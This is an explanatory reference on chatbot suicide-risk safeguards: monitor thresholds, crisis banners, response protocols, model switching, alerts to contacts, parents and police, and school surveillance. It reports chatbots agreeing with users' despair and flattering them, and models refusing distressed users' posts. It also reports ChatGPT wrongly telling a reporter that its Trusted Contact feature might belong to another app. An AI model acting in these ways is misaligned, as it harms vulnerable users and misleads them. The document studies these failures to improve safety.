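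A monitor that answers only "crisis" or "no crisis" still has a threshold, but it is hidden. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three language models on the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%, although they largely agreed on which items to flag. Measured against a psychologist's judgments, the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a crisis. A company that replaced Claude with GPT-5 in such a monitor could see its flags fall by a third even if its users and instructions stayed the same. Before switching, it should run both models on the same labelled messages and ask for a score instead of a yes or no, so that it can set the new threshold itself.

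## Choosing how the chatbot responds to a flag

Responses to a flag range from showing a banner, which leaves the conversation unchanged, to ending the conversation. Between these, the system can give the main model instructions, send the message to a different model, or withhold a reply. The more a response disrupts the conversation, the higher the threshold for triggering it has to be.

### A banner beside the conversation

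On Claude.ai, a detection system separate from the main model triggers the banner. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss it, and it won't appear again for about two hours. It offers helplines near the user and a digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. A safety plan is a short guide that people write for themselves, listing their warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Koko's version takes about five minutes and needs no account. Anthropic suggests writing one when feeling a little steadier, so the plan may suit someone who made a passing dark remark better than someone in acute crisis, who needs a helpline or emergency services.

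Anthropic says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. Under the decision rule for thresholds, the company treats the benefit of a correct banner as much larger than the harm of a mistaken one. The design helps keep that harm small because ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive any of the conversation.

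The two-hour gap between banners limits the harm further. A novelist whose chapter sets off the monitor 24 times in four hours would see the banner about twice. But someone who sees it after a vague remark and describes a plan 40 minutes later would not get a second one. A much higher score could override the gap, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

The banner also doesn't change what the main model writes, and neither does Ash's. A reply that is cold or agrees that life is pointless still reaches the user, with a helpline number above it.

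### Guidance for the main model

A system can improve the reply itself by giving the main model instructions that the user doesn't see. Sword Health's safety layer does this by adding a response protocol after its classifier and reasoning check have both flagged a message. Areias and colleagues based the protocol on clinical guidelines, screening questions such as those in the Columbia scale, and established methods of safety planning.

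To measure the effect, the team had a language model play patients in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. Each conversation ran normally until the layer first confirmed a risk, then split into two branches. The main model received the protocol in one branch and continued without it in the other. Both branches had the same history, so any difference after the split came from the protocol or from chance. After removing duplicates and two failures, the team had 662 transcripts.

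Five licensed psychologists, who had not been told there were two versions, labelled the risk and then rated how the chatbot handled it. A proper response had to be clear and proportionate to the risk, with suitable questions, crisis resources and follow-up. The table gives the estimated share of each kind of response, adjusted for differences between raters.

| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with protocol | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with protocol |
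|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Ignored or dismissed the risk | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The two models rarely ignored the risk. Their usual mistake was doing too little about it, and the protocol corrected most of these mistakes. It also nearly eliminated the difference between the models, which helps small companies that can't afford the better one. The size of the improvement is uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, whose gain of 25.6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50.

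The comparison somewhat favours the protocol, because the psychologists' rating scale rewards many of the things the protocol tells the model to do. The psychologists agreed moderately on whether a response was proper, but less on whether the chatbot had kept its rapport with the patient (an alpha of 0.30). Qwen's rapport ratings improved slightly with the protocol and GPT-5-chat's showed no clear change, but the psychologists disagreed so much that these ratings could miss a real loss of warmth.

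In about a fifth of risky conversations, the layer raised its flag two or more turns after the psychologists did. This delay matters more when a flag sends guidance to the main model than when it shows the user a banner. A late banner still lists the same helplines, but if guidance is late, the main model has already answered the user's first disclosures without it, and those answers stay in the conversation.

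The evidence also has a gap on false alarms. The psychologists rated responses only in conversations where they saw risk, so Areias and colleagues don't know how the protocol affected the 15% of safe conversations that the layer wrongly flagged. The problem may be smaller for suicide risk, because none of the 136 safe conversations set off a self-harm flag. All of the roughly 20 false alarms were about danger to other people. Still, the true rate of false self-harm flags could be as high as about 2%, and at that rate a general-purpose chatbot would wrongly flag many conversations because so many of its conversations are safe.

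### Why a warning alone is not enough

A developer could pass the monitor's verdict to the main model without a response protocol. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on eight models and 3,247 social media posts. Each model answered the posts in four conditions: with no extra information, with labels describing the post, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as missing signs of suicide risk or giving wrong information about sources of help.

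The table shows the share of replies with at least one fault on 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

| Model | Post alone | With labels | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
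| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The labels made four models clearly worse and none clearly better. Most of the added faults were failures to notice or respond to distress, which rose from 37.7% to 55.1% of replies for GPT-4o-mini. These failures increased even though the labels gave the models more information about the user's distress. The prompt included an instruction not to mention the labels, which may have made the models less likely to name the danger at all.

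The Reddit labels were also themes, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, rather than judgments that the user was at risk. On the other two sets of posts, the label indicated that the post described self-harm. The results there were mixed, so developers can't rely on a bare warning to improve responses. On posts from X, faults fell from 21.4% to 9.1% for MedGemma but rose from 24.3% to 67.4% for Gemma-3-27B, which often recommended unsuitable resources or the wrong level of urgency.

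The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 model-dataset combinations, and together with the labels it did so in all 24. It sets out three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should say plainly that it is worried, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and crisis-line numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and end by asking whether they are safe now. The reply should be under about 150 words and give no general advice. At the middle level, the model asks directly about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a simple coping exercise. At the lowest, it helps with whatever the person asked and doesn't raise suicide unless the post calls for it. At every level, the model must never claim to have contacted anyone or promise confidentiality.

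As in Sword Health's study, the checklist of faults overlaps with the instructions, so some of the improvement comes from that overlap. Goel and colleagues tested single posts rather than conversations, and a low fault rate doesn't show that a person in crisis would find the reply helpful.

When the models received only the protocol, they chose the level of concern themselves. This helps when the monitor raises many false alarms, because a main model that receives the protocol while helping with a crime novel can choose the lowest level and continue. But it could also dismiss a real disclosure as fiction.

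If the protocol works this well without labels, a developer could put it in the main model's permanent instructions instead of waiting for a flag. Anthropic already includes guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's permanent instructions. But Areias and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate despite such instructions, mainly because the model took too little account of the conversation. Inserting the protocol after a flag puts it close to the flagged message, which may help in long conversations, though neither team compared the two approaches directly.

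### After the user declines help

Most protocols concentrate on the first response to a disclosure. Current chatbots already handle this consistently, if the test is only whether they suggest outside help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September. The chatbots suggested contacting someone outside the chat in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply.

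The simulated user then refused the suggestion to seek outside help each time the chatbot made it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the suggestion an average of 0.01 times, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.94 times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped suggesting it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the team tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

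A chatbot can keep referring a user to help without checking whether they are safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referrals, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention courses teach. Those courses train people to find out what is stopping someone from getting help, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%) asked about this.

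Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without the added instructions, banners and monitors of consumer apps, and their simulated user never softened or explained a refusal. But a system that inserts guidance could easily record that the user has declined help and change its instructions for the next turn. The new instructions could have the main model ask what puts the user off calling, for example, and raise the subject again later if the user described a plan. Inserting the same crisis instructions at every turn would probably produce repetition like Gemini's.

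### Switching to another model

A system can also send a flagged message to a model that handles distress better. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said they followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

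OpenAI soon changed this arrangement. Its *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October it retrained its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to distress. OpenAI said the model now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant to give users a quicker answer. It retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI also withdrew the router, including the routing of distressed messages, for users of the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. OpenAI said the newer fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. The release notes up to 28 May 2026 don't list a return of distress routing for free users or specify which model now receives such messages from subscribers.

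OpenAI's retreat makes sense if the default model has caught up with the specialist. The value of a switch depends on the gap between the two models and on how often the monitor is right. Suppose the default model answers 75% of risky messages well and the specialist 95%. At the 31% precision in this reference's first example, only about one switch in 16 would turn a poor reply to someone at risk into a good one. If the default model improves to 90%, that falls to about one in 65, while every mistaken switch still changes the chatbot's tone in the middle of someone's story. OpenAI says that its work on the default model in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Such improvements also help users whom the monitor misses and who would therefore never be switched.

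### Withholding or replacing a reply

A system can block harmful replies by holding each reply until the monitor has checked it, though the wait is awkward for chatbots that display their answers word by word. The developer then has to decide what the user sees in place of a blocked reply.

A fixed message is the safest choice in one sense, because clinicians can approve every word in advance, but it can't respond to what the person has said. The system could also have the main model generate a new reply with guidance, which takes longer and requires a second check. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and to answer the rest cautiously where it can. Someone who asks for dangerous information while describing a terrible week would still get a reply about the week.

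*PsychoSafe* (2026) offers a four-part template for refusals that includes a self-help step matched to the type of risk. For suicide and self-harm, this step comes from safety planning. If a message involves several kinds of risk, the model addresses suicide first.

A bare refusal can be harmful. Most of the models that Goel and colleagues tested rarely refused to engage with posts, but Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of them and Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. To find out why, the team used requests unrelated to suicide to look for a pattern in these two models' internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The same pattern predicted which suicidal posts the models would refuse, so they may be treating some cries for help much like requests for something dangerous.

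Suppressing the pattern nearly eliminated explicit refusals, but on a set of Reddit posts that included all the ones Phi-4-mini had refused to answer, the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. A system that blocks refusals or harmful replies also needs a better reply to send instead.

### Recovering a conversation that has gone wrong

By the time a monitor flags drift, the main model may have agreed with the user's despair for many turns. The model rereads those replies before writing the next one and tends to continue in the same manner, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

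Anthropic tested this with real conversations that users had shared through Claude's feedback button, in which they described mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly. Anthropic gave each one to a newer model partway through, as if the earlier replies were its own, and checked whether the model responded appropriately. The table compares the results with those of two easier tests.

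| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations from the start | Real conversations taken over partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models, all from 2025, scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other on single messages but differed by up to 55 points on the conversations they took over. A developer who tested only single messages would have thought them almost equally safe. The columns use different scenarios, so Opus 4.5's higher score in the last column doesn't mean that it performs better when recovering a conversation than when starting a new one.

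Anthropic's test also shows how well switching models can work, because each model took over a conversation that another had begun. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, and Opus 4.1 only 36%. A system that switches models late in a conversation should therefore choose the replacement by how well it recovers from another model's earlier responses.

Recovering from flattery seems to be harder. In a similar test on conversations where Claude might have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some probably needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back on users, who can find this excessive. These results matter for suicide risk because drift often starts with the chatbot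 agreeing with the user.

Newer tests let the conversation develop. The mental-health section of OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. These tests can show whether a model starts giving bad replies, but developers also need the takeover test to find out whether it can recover from them.

### Ending the conversation

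Ending the conversation is the most drastic response that doesn't involve other people. The Raine family's lawyers criticise OpenAI for never having done it, and a chatbot that is encouraging someone to die should certainly stop. But one of the scripted refusals that Nepal and colleagues used was "you're the only one I can actually talk to", and someone who means that could experience a closed chat as another rejection. They could also immediately open a new conversation, and the monitor may have no record of the old one.

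A restart might be a better option when the main model's own replies have become dangerous. The system would close the conversation, explain why in plain words, show the helplines and open a new conversation with a short factual note about the risk. The new conversation would not contain the main model's earlier messages agreeing with the user. *DelusionEval* offers some indirect support for this approach, since adding 350 earlier messages made GPT-5.4 less likely to discourage self-harm. But a novelist flagged by mistake would lose the whole working history of a book, so a restart needs a far higher threshold than a banner.

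## Deciding when to involve other people

Alerting someone else needs a much higher threshold than showing the user a banner. A user can dismiss a mistaken banner, but nobody can take back a message telling a mother that her son may be suicidal. The message also reveals something he wrote in private, and she may react with anger or panic.

The recipient's reaction to an alert is hard to predict. Two examples come from American schools using Gaggle, a program that scans what students write on school accounts. In Tennessee, it flagged a 13-year-old girl's joke about killing Mexicans, made to friends who were teasing her about her tan, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation). Gaggle's chief executive said the school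 hadn't used the software as intended. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed an LGBTQ+ student to an unsupportive family (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). The advocate did not say that the alert was wrong about the self-harm, and even a correct alert can do this kind of damage.

### Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

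OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes an optional alert system for adults. It works in six steps:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
3. The monitor flags a conversation that may indicate a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
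5. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation, with a target of under one hour.
6. If the reviewers see a possible serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice with no transcript or details of the chat.

The warning to the user is probably the best part of this design. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation doesn't go to reviewers unless the user has received the warning. That gives the user a chance to call the contact first and explain in their own words. The drawback is that users also see the warning when the monitor is wrong. A novelist writing about suicide might spend an hour wondering whether her brother is about to get a worrying message.

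The notice says only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact can't tell whether the user made a vague remark or described a plan, so they have to ask. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask plainly about suicide, and says research shows that the question doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. It also warns against making the person feel guilty, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt everyone. This advice may prevent some bad reactions, but letting users choose the contact probably prevents more.

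An hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI says the feature isn't an emergency service and that ChatGPT will still point users to helplines, which it can do at once.

The feature can't help people who don't know it exists. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked how users learn about it for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026). ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked the chatbot about it by voice, it said she might be thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

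Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, found the setup steps simple but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. That is a good reason to offer the feature to everyone in advance, as Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University recommended to NPR.

OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week had a trusted contact, the feature could alert someone for at most 12,000 of them and would have nobody to notify for the rest.

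### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can also alert a teenager's parent if the two have linked their accounts, and these alerts are on by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check serious self-harm concerns before the parent receives a brief notice, again without a transcript. The page does not mention warning the teenager beforehand, so the parent may know about the alert first. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT then tells the parent.

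In July 2026, Meta introduced similar alerts for its Meta AI chatbot for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags conversations, and people review every flag before an alert goes out.

Both companies lean towards alerting parents when the risk is unclear. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its system may sometimes raise a false alarm, but says it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. Meta says it will alert the parent if a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Neither company says how likely danger must be to trigger an alert, or how many alerts have been mistaken.

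The rule for ambiguous cases can matter more than the quality of the monitor. Suppose reviewers read 100 flagged conversations, of which 20 clearly show risk, 30 are clearly harmless and 50 are ambiguous. Ten of the ambiguous ones are from teenagers who are at risk. If reviewers alert parents only when the risk is clear, they send 20 correct alerts and miss those 10 teenagers. If they also alert parents in the ambiguous cases, they miss none of them but send 70 alerts, 40 of them mistaken. This frightens four families by mistake for each additional at-risk teenager reached, and whether that is acceptable depends largely on how those families react.

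Meta's earlier system, which covers Instagram searches, alerts parents only after a teen makes a few searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that unnecessary notifications could make all of them less useful.

Alerts can also fail to arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, Los Angeles Times, October 2026) covers a report of such failures. A parent who has switched on alerts may take silence to mean that all is well, so a missed case could be worse than having no alerts.

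### How many reviewers it takes

Human review makes alerts more accurate, but it is only possible if the monitor doesn't raise too many flags for people to read. If a monitor raises a million flags a week and each takes five minutes to read, reviewers need about 83,300 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that is about 2,100 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays, training or breaks.

Reducing the number of reviewers without missing more people requires better precision. The table assumes that the monitor flags 10,000 real cases a week and that only the number of false alarms changes.

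| Precision | Flags per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2,083 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 208 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 42 |
| 90% | 11,111 | 23 |

An automated verifier that raised precision from 1% to 10% would therefore save about 1,900 jobs' worth of reading.

A one-hour target makes staffing harder because flags don't arrive evenly. A million flags a week is about 6,000 an hour, which keeps roughly 500 reviewers busy day and night. If flags arrived at twice that rate for three hours, those reviewers would fall about 18,000 conversations behind, and someone flagged at the end of the rush would wait three hours. Reviewers could take the highest scores first, but that helps only if the scores separate urgent cases from the rest.

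Trusted Contact avoids much of this work because users have to opt in. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of safe ChatGPT users, as in the earlier example, would flag about 9.1 million people a week in total, and reviewing them all would take about 19,000 staff. If 1% of the flagged users had a trusted contact, 190 staff would be enough.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. One worker used to feel that she was reading people's diaries for a living. Users lose privacy when staff read their conversations, even if no alert follows. At 1% precision, staff read 99 private conversations that show no real risk for every one that does.

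### The record in schools

American schools have used automated alerts for much longer than chatbot companies have. Bryan and Lurye reported in March 2025 that about 1,500 school districts used Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. An algorithm scans the students' writing and searches and sends screenshots to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think a case may be serious.

Many of the alerts are still nonissues. Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to Lurye, and over 200 were false alarms caused by homework. The figure covers nudity and violence as well as self-harm, so the share for suicide alone could be higher or lower. The officials may also have dismissed some students who needed help. Even so, the figure suggests that human review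 can't be relied on to remove most false alarms.

Officials in Lawrence also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Vancouver, Washington, a school counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know a child is struggling until an alert prompts the school to call. The counsellor received only three or four alerts a month, few enough to follow up properly. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes an elementary school counsellor who got a call because a pupil had searched "how to die". The child was only curious, but the counsellor said other alerts had let her step in when it mattered.

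False alarms add up over a school year. In Vancouver, monitoring raised alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, perhaps partly because students there write more stories and poems. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

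The alerts also leave records that others can read. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that had no password protection. At least six screenshots may have outed students to school staff.

It is uncertain whether any of this prevents suicides. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon, another school monitoring tool, with 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjustments for population and region.

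That is encouraging but weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference. Counties that buy such software may also hire more counsellors. The effect is also suspiciously large. If half the young people in a county attended schools with Beacon, the tool would have had to prevent about 53% of suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. It is also unclear whether the study was independent. In a footnote to its announcement, GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, says "We analyzed" the data.

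*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), an independent study, examined the practices described on 14 monitoring companies' websites but did not measure outcomes. Ten companies said they used AI to flag students, but only six mentioned a human review team. Twelve monitored students around the clock, including outside school. The researchers found little research on whether the products work. Bryan and Lurye also cite a 2023 RAND study that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

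An alert helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, or roughly the price of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors. Alerting a parent or friend who doesn't know how to respond has the same problem, which is a good reason to send advice with every notice.

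### When companies call the police

OpenAI and Meta have taken different positions on contacting emergency services about suicide risk. In its 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private, but would report imminent threats against other people. In September 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers, for example if a life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached.

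OpenAI makes some police referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes a company post about safeguards against violence. The post doesn't break down the referrals, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned suicide.

Meta is building a way to alert emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and says it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide last year. It doesn't say how many of those people were in danger or what happened to them.

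There is little evidence on how unwanted police visits affect people flagged by software. The closest figures come from Polk County, Florida, where the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. The hospitalisations may have saved some students' lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a very high number of children who go through such an examination remember it as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published how the 72 students fared afterwards, so we can't tell from these figures whether the alerts did more good than harm.

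Police can also become involved without a chatbot company calling them. Gaggle may ask officers to check on a student if nobody at the school answers the phone. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police when alerts arrive after hours. OpenAI advises trusted contacts to call emergency services if they think the person is in immediate danger. A friend who receives a vague notice at 2 a.m. and can't reach the user may well call, even if the user is only asleep.

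A police visit probably makes sense only when the danger is immediate and gentler options have failed. A monitor's score alone shouldn't trigger one, because the monitor can't check where the user is, whether anyone is with them or whether they have already called for help. A trained reviewer can't check most of this either, but could look for answers in the conversation.

### Connection and silence

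The main argument for alerts is that some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to her job search. A short alert might have shown her parents how serious her condition was.

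Contact with other people probably helps. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reports earlier evidence that people who contact crisis lines often have fewer suicidal thoughts straight afterwards. But those people chose to call, and the benefit may be smaller or absent when a company contacts someone else on a user's behalf.

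When users choose the contact in advance, an alert is more like asking for help. Whiteside's organisation ran focus groups with members of its support groups for people with suicidal thoughts or past attempts, who wanted a way to name someone while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant to sign up, partly because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have someone to talk to, and reach few people as silent as Rottenberg was.

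Compulsory alerts would cover more people but could stop some of them from disclosing anything. Bryan and Lurye describe Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma who stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, after she learned that her school used Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor who praised the software also said students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. The Durham school board dropped Gaggle in 2023 over the risk of outing students and damaging their trust in adults.

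These accounts show that some students go quiet, but not how many, or whether suicidal students do so more than others. Monitoring can also lead students to speak up. A middle school student near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to reach school staff, knowing they would read the messages.

A company could easily miss from its own figures that some users stay silent because they fear an alert. Suppose 1,000 users would mention suicidal thoughts if they trusted the chatbot to keep this private, and the monitor catches 90% of such disclosures. If 300 of these users stay silent, the monitor flags 630 people instead of 900. Its measured sensitivity is still 90%, because people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts don't appear in the test. The 300 also miss the banner and the more careful reply, which they might have accepted. To detect the loss, the company would have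 to introduce alerts for some users before others and compare how often each group discloses suicidal thoughts.

Asking the user first may reduce the fear. The school chatbot in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* tells a flagged student that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This should stop many false alarms before they reach an adult at school, and it gives the student some say in what happens. But a student who is afraid of the alert has a reason to answer no, and the clinician may not read the chat until the next day.

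## Measuring what interventions cost users

To set a threshold, a company needs some estimate of the harm a mistaken response does. It could measure much of this harm from its logs, since some people close the chat after an interruption, and others come back less often or stop mentioning how they feel. Most of the published evidence, though, comes from interviews, small surveys and forum posts.

| Cost | What a company could measure | How the figure can mislead |
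|---|---|---|
| Interrupted work for people who aren't at risk | Conversations abandoned soon after a flag | Some users had finished anyway |
| A sense of dismissal in people who are | Short surveys, interviews, complaints | Those who felt worst may not answer |
| Less disclosure afterwards | How often users mention distress in later weeks | Silence looks the same as recovery |
| Banners ignored through repetition | Helpline clicks and dismissals at the first, second and tenth showing | People can call without clicking |
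| Users who leave for a less careful product | Return visits after a week and a month | The logs don't show where people went |

Researchers can estimate how the banner affects return visits by comparing users just above and just below the score that triggers it. Comparing all flagged users with everyone else would mix the banner's effect with the effect of distress, because flagged users are more distressed to begin with. If the banner appears at scores above 0.80, users who scored 0.79 and 0.81 are about equally likely to be at risk, but only those who scored 0.81 saw it. If a smaller share of them return the following week, the banner is probably the reason. This method requires a lot of users, and the result may not hold for people with much higher scores.

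### Interrupting people who aren't at risk

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The questions covered refusals in general, including replies that steer the user elsewhere, so few of the examples involve a suicide monitor, but a false alarm probably feels much the same. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now tires him more than several did when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and began to wonder what the company might do with his words. A woman who asked about the ritual use of a prayer said "the safety model pops up" to tell her it couldn't break curses. She found such replies insulting.

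A count of abandoned chats would miss this kind of damage if the user carried on but trusted the chatbot less.

Survey participants reported milder effects. They rated the psychological impact of refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. These scores are fairly neutral, even though the researchers took the scenarios largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Participants also rated the long-term effects more favourably (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). A survey shown right after a flag may therefore overstate the harm, so a company should ask again some weeks later.

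Hiding a safeguard may not reduce friction for every user. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without its safety summaries, but one woman told Tang and colleagues that she preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirections. With a blunt refusal, she knew that something she had written had triggered the system. She called gentle redirections "camouflage" because they mixed stock phrases into a voice she relied on for support.

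### Dismissing people in distress

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts in May and June 2025 from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

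This doesn't mean that helpline messages never work. Even if the people were a random sample, zero out of 53 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Over half of them had never tried a helpline, and only four described being actively suicidal when they opened the chat. Many did something else that helps: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. A company that counted only helpline clicks would have recorded all 53 conversations as failures. Ajmani and colleagues recommend keeping the referral but first helping people work out whom to contact and what to say.

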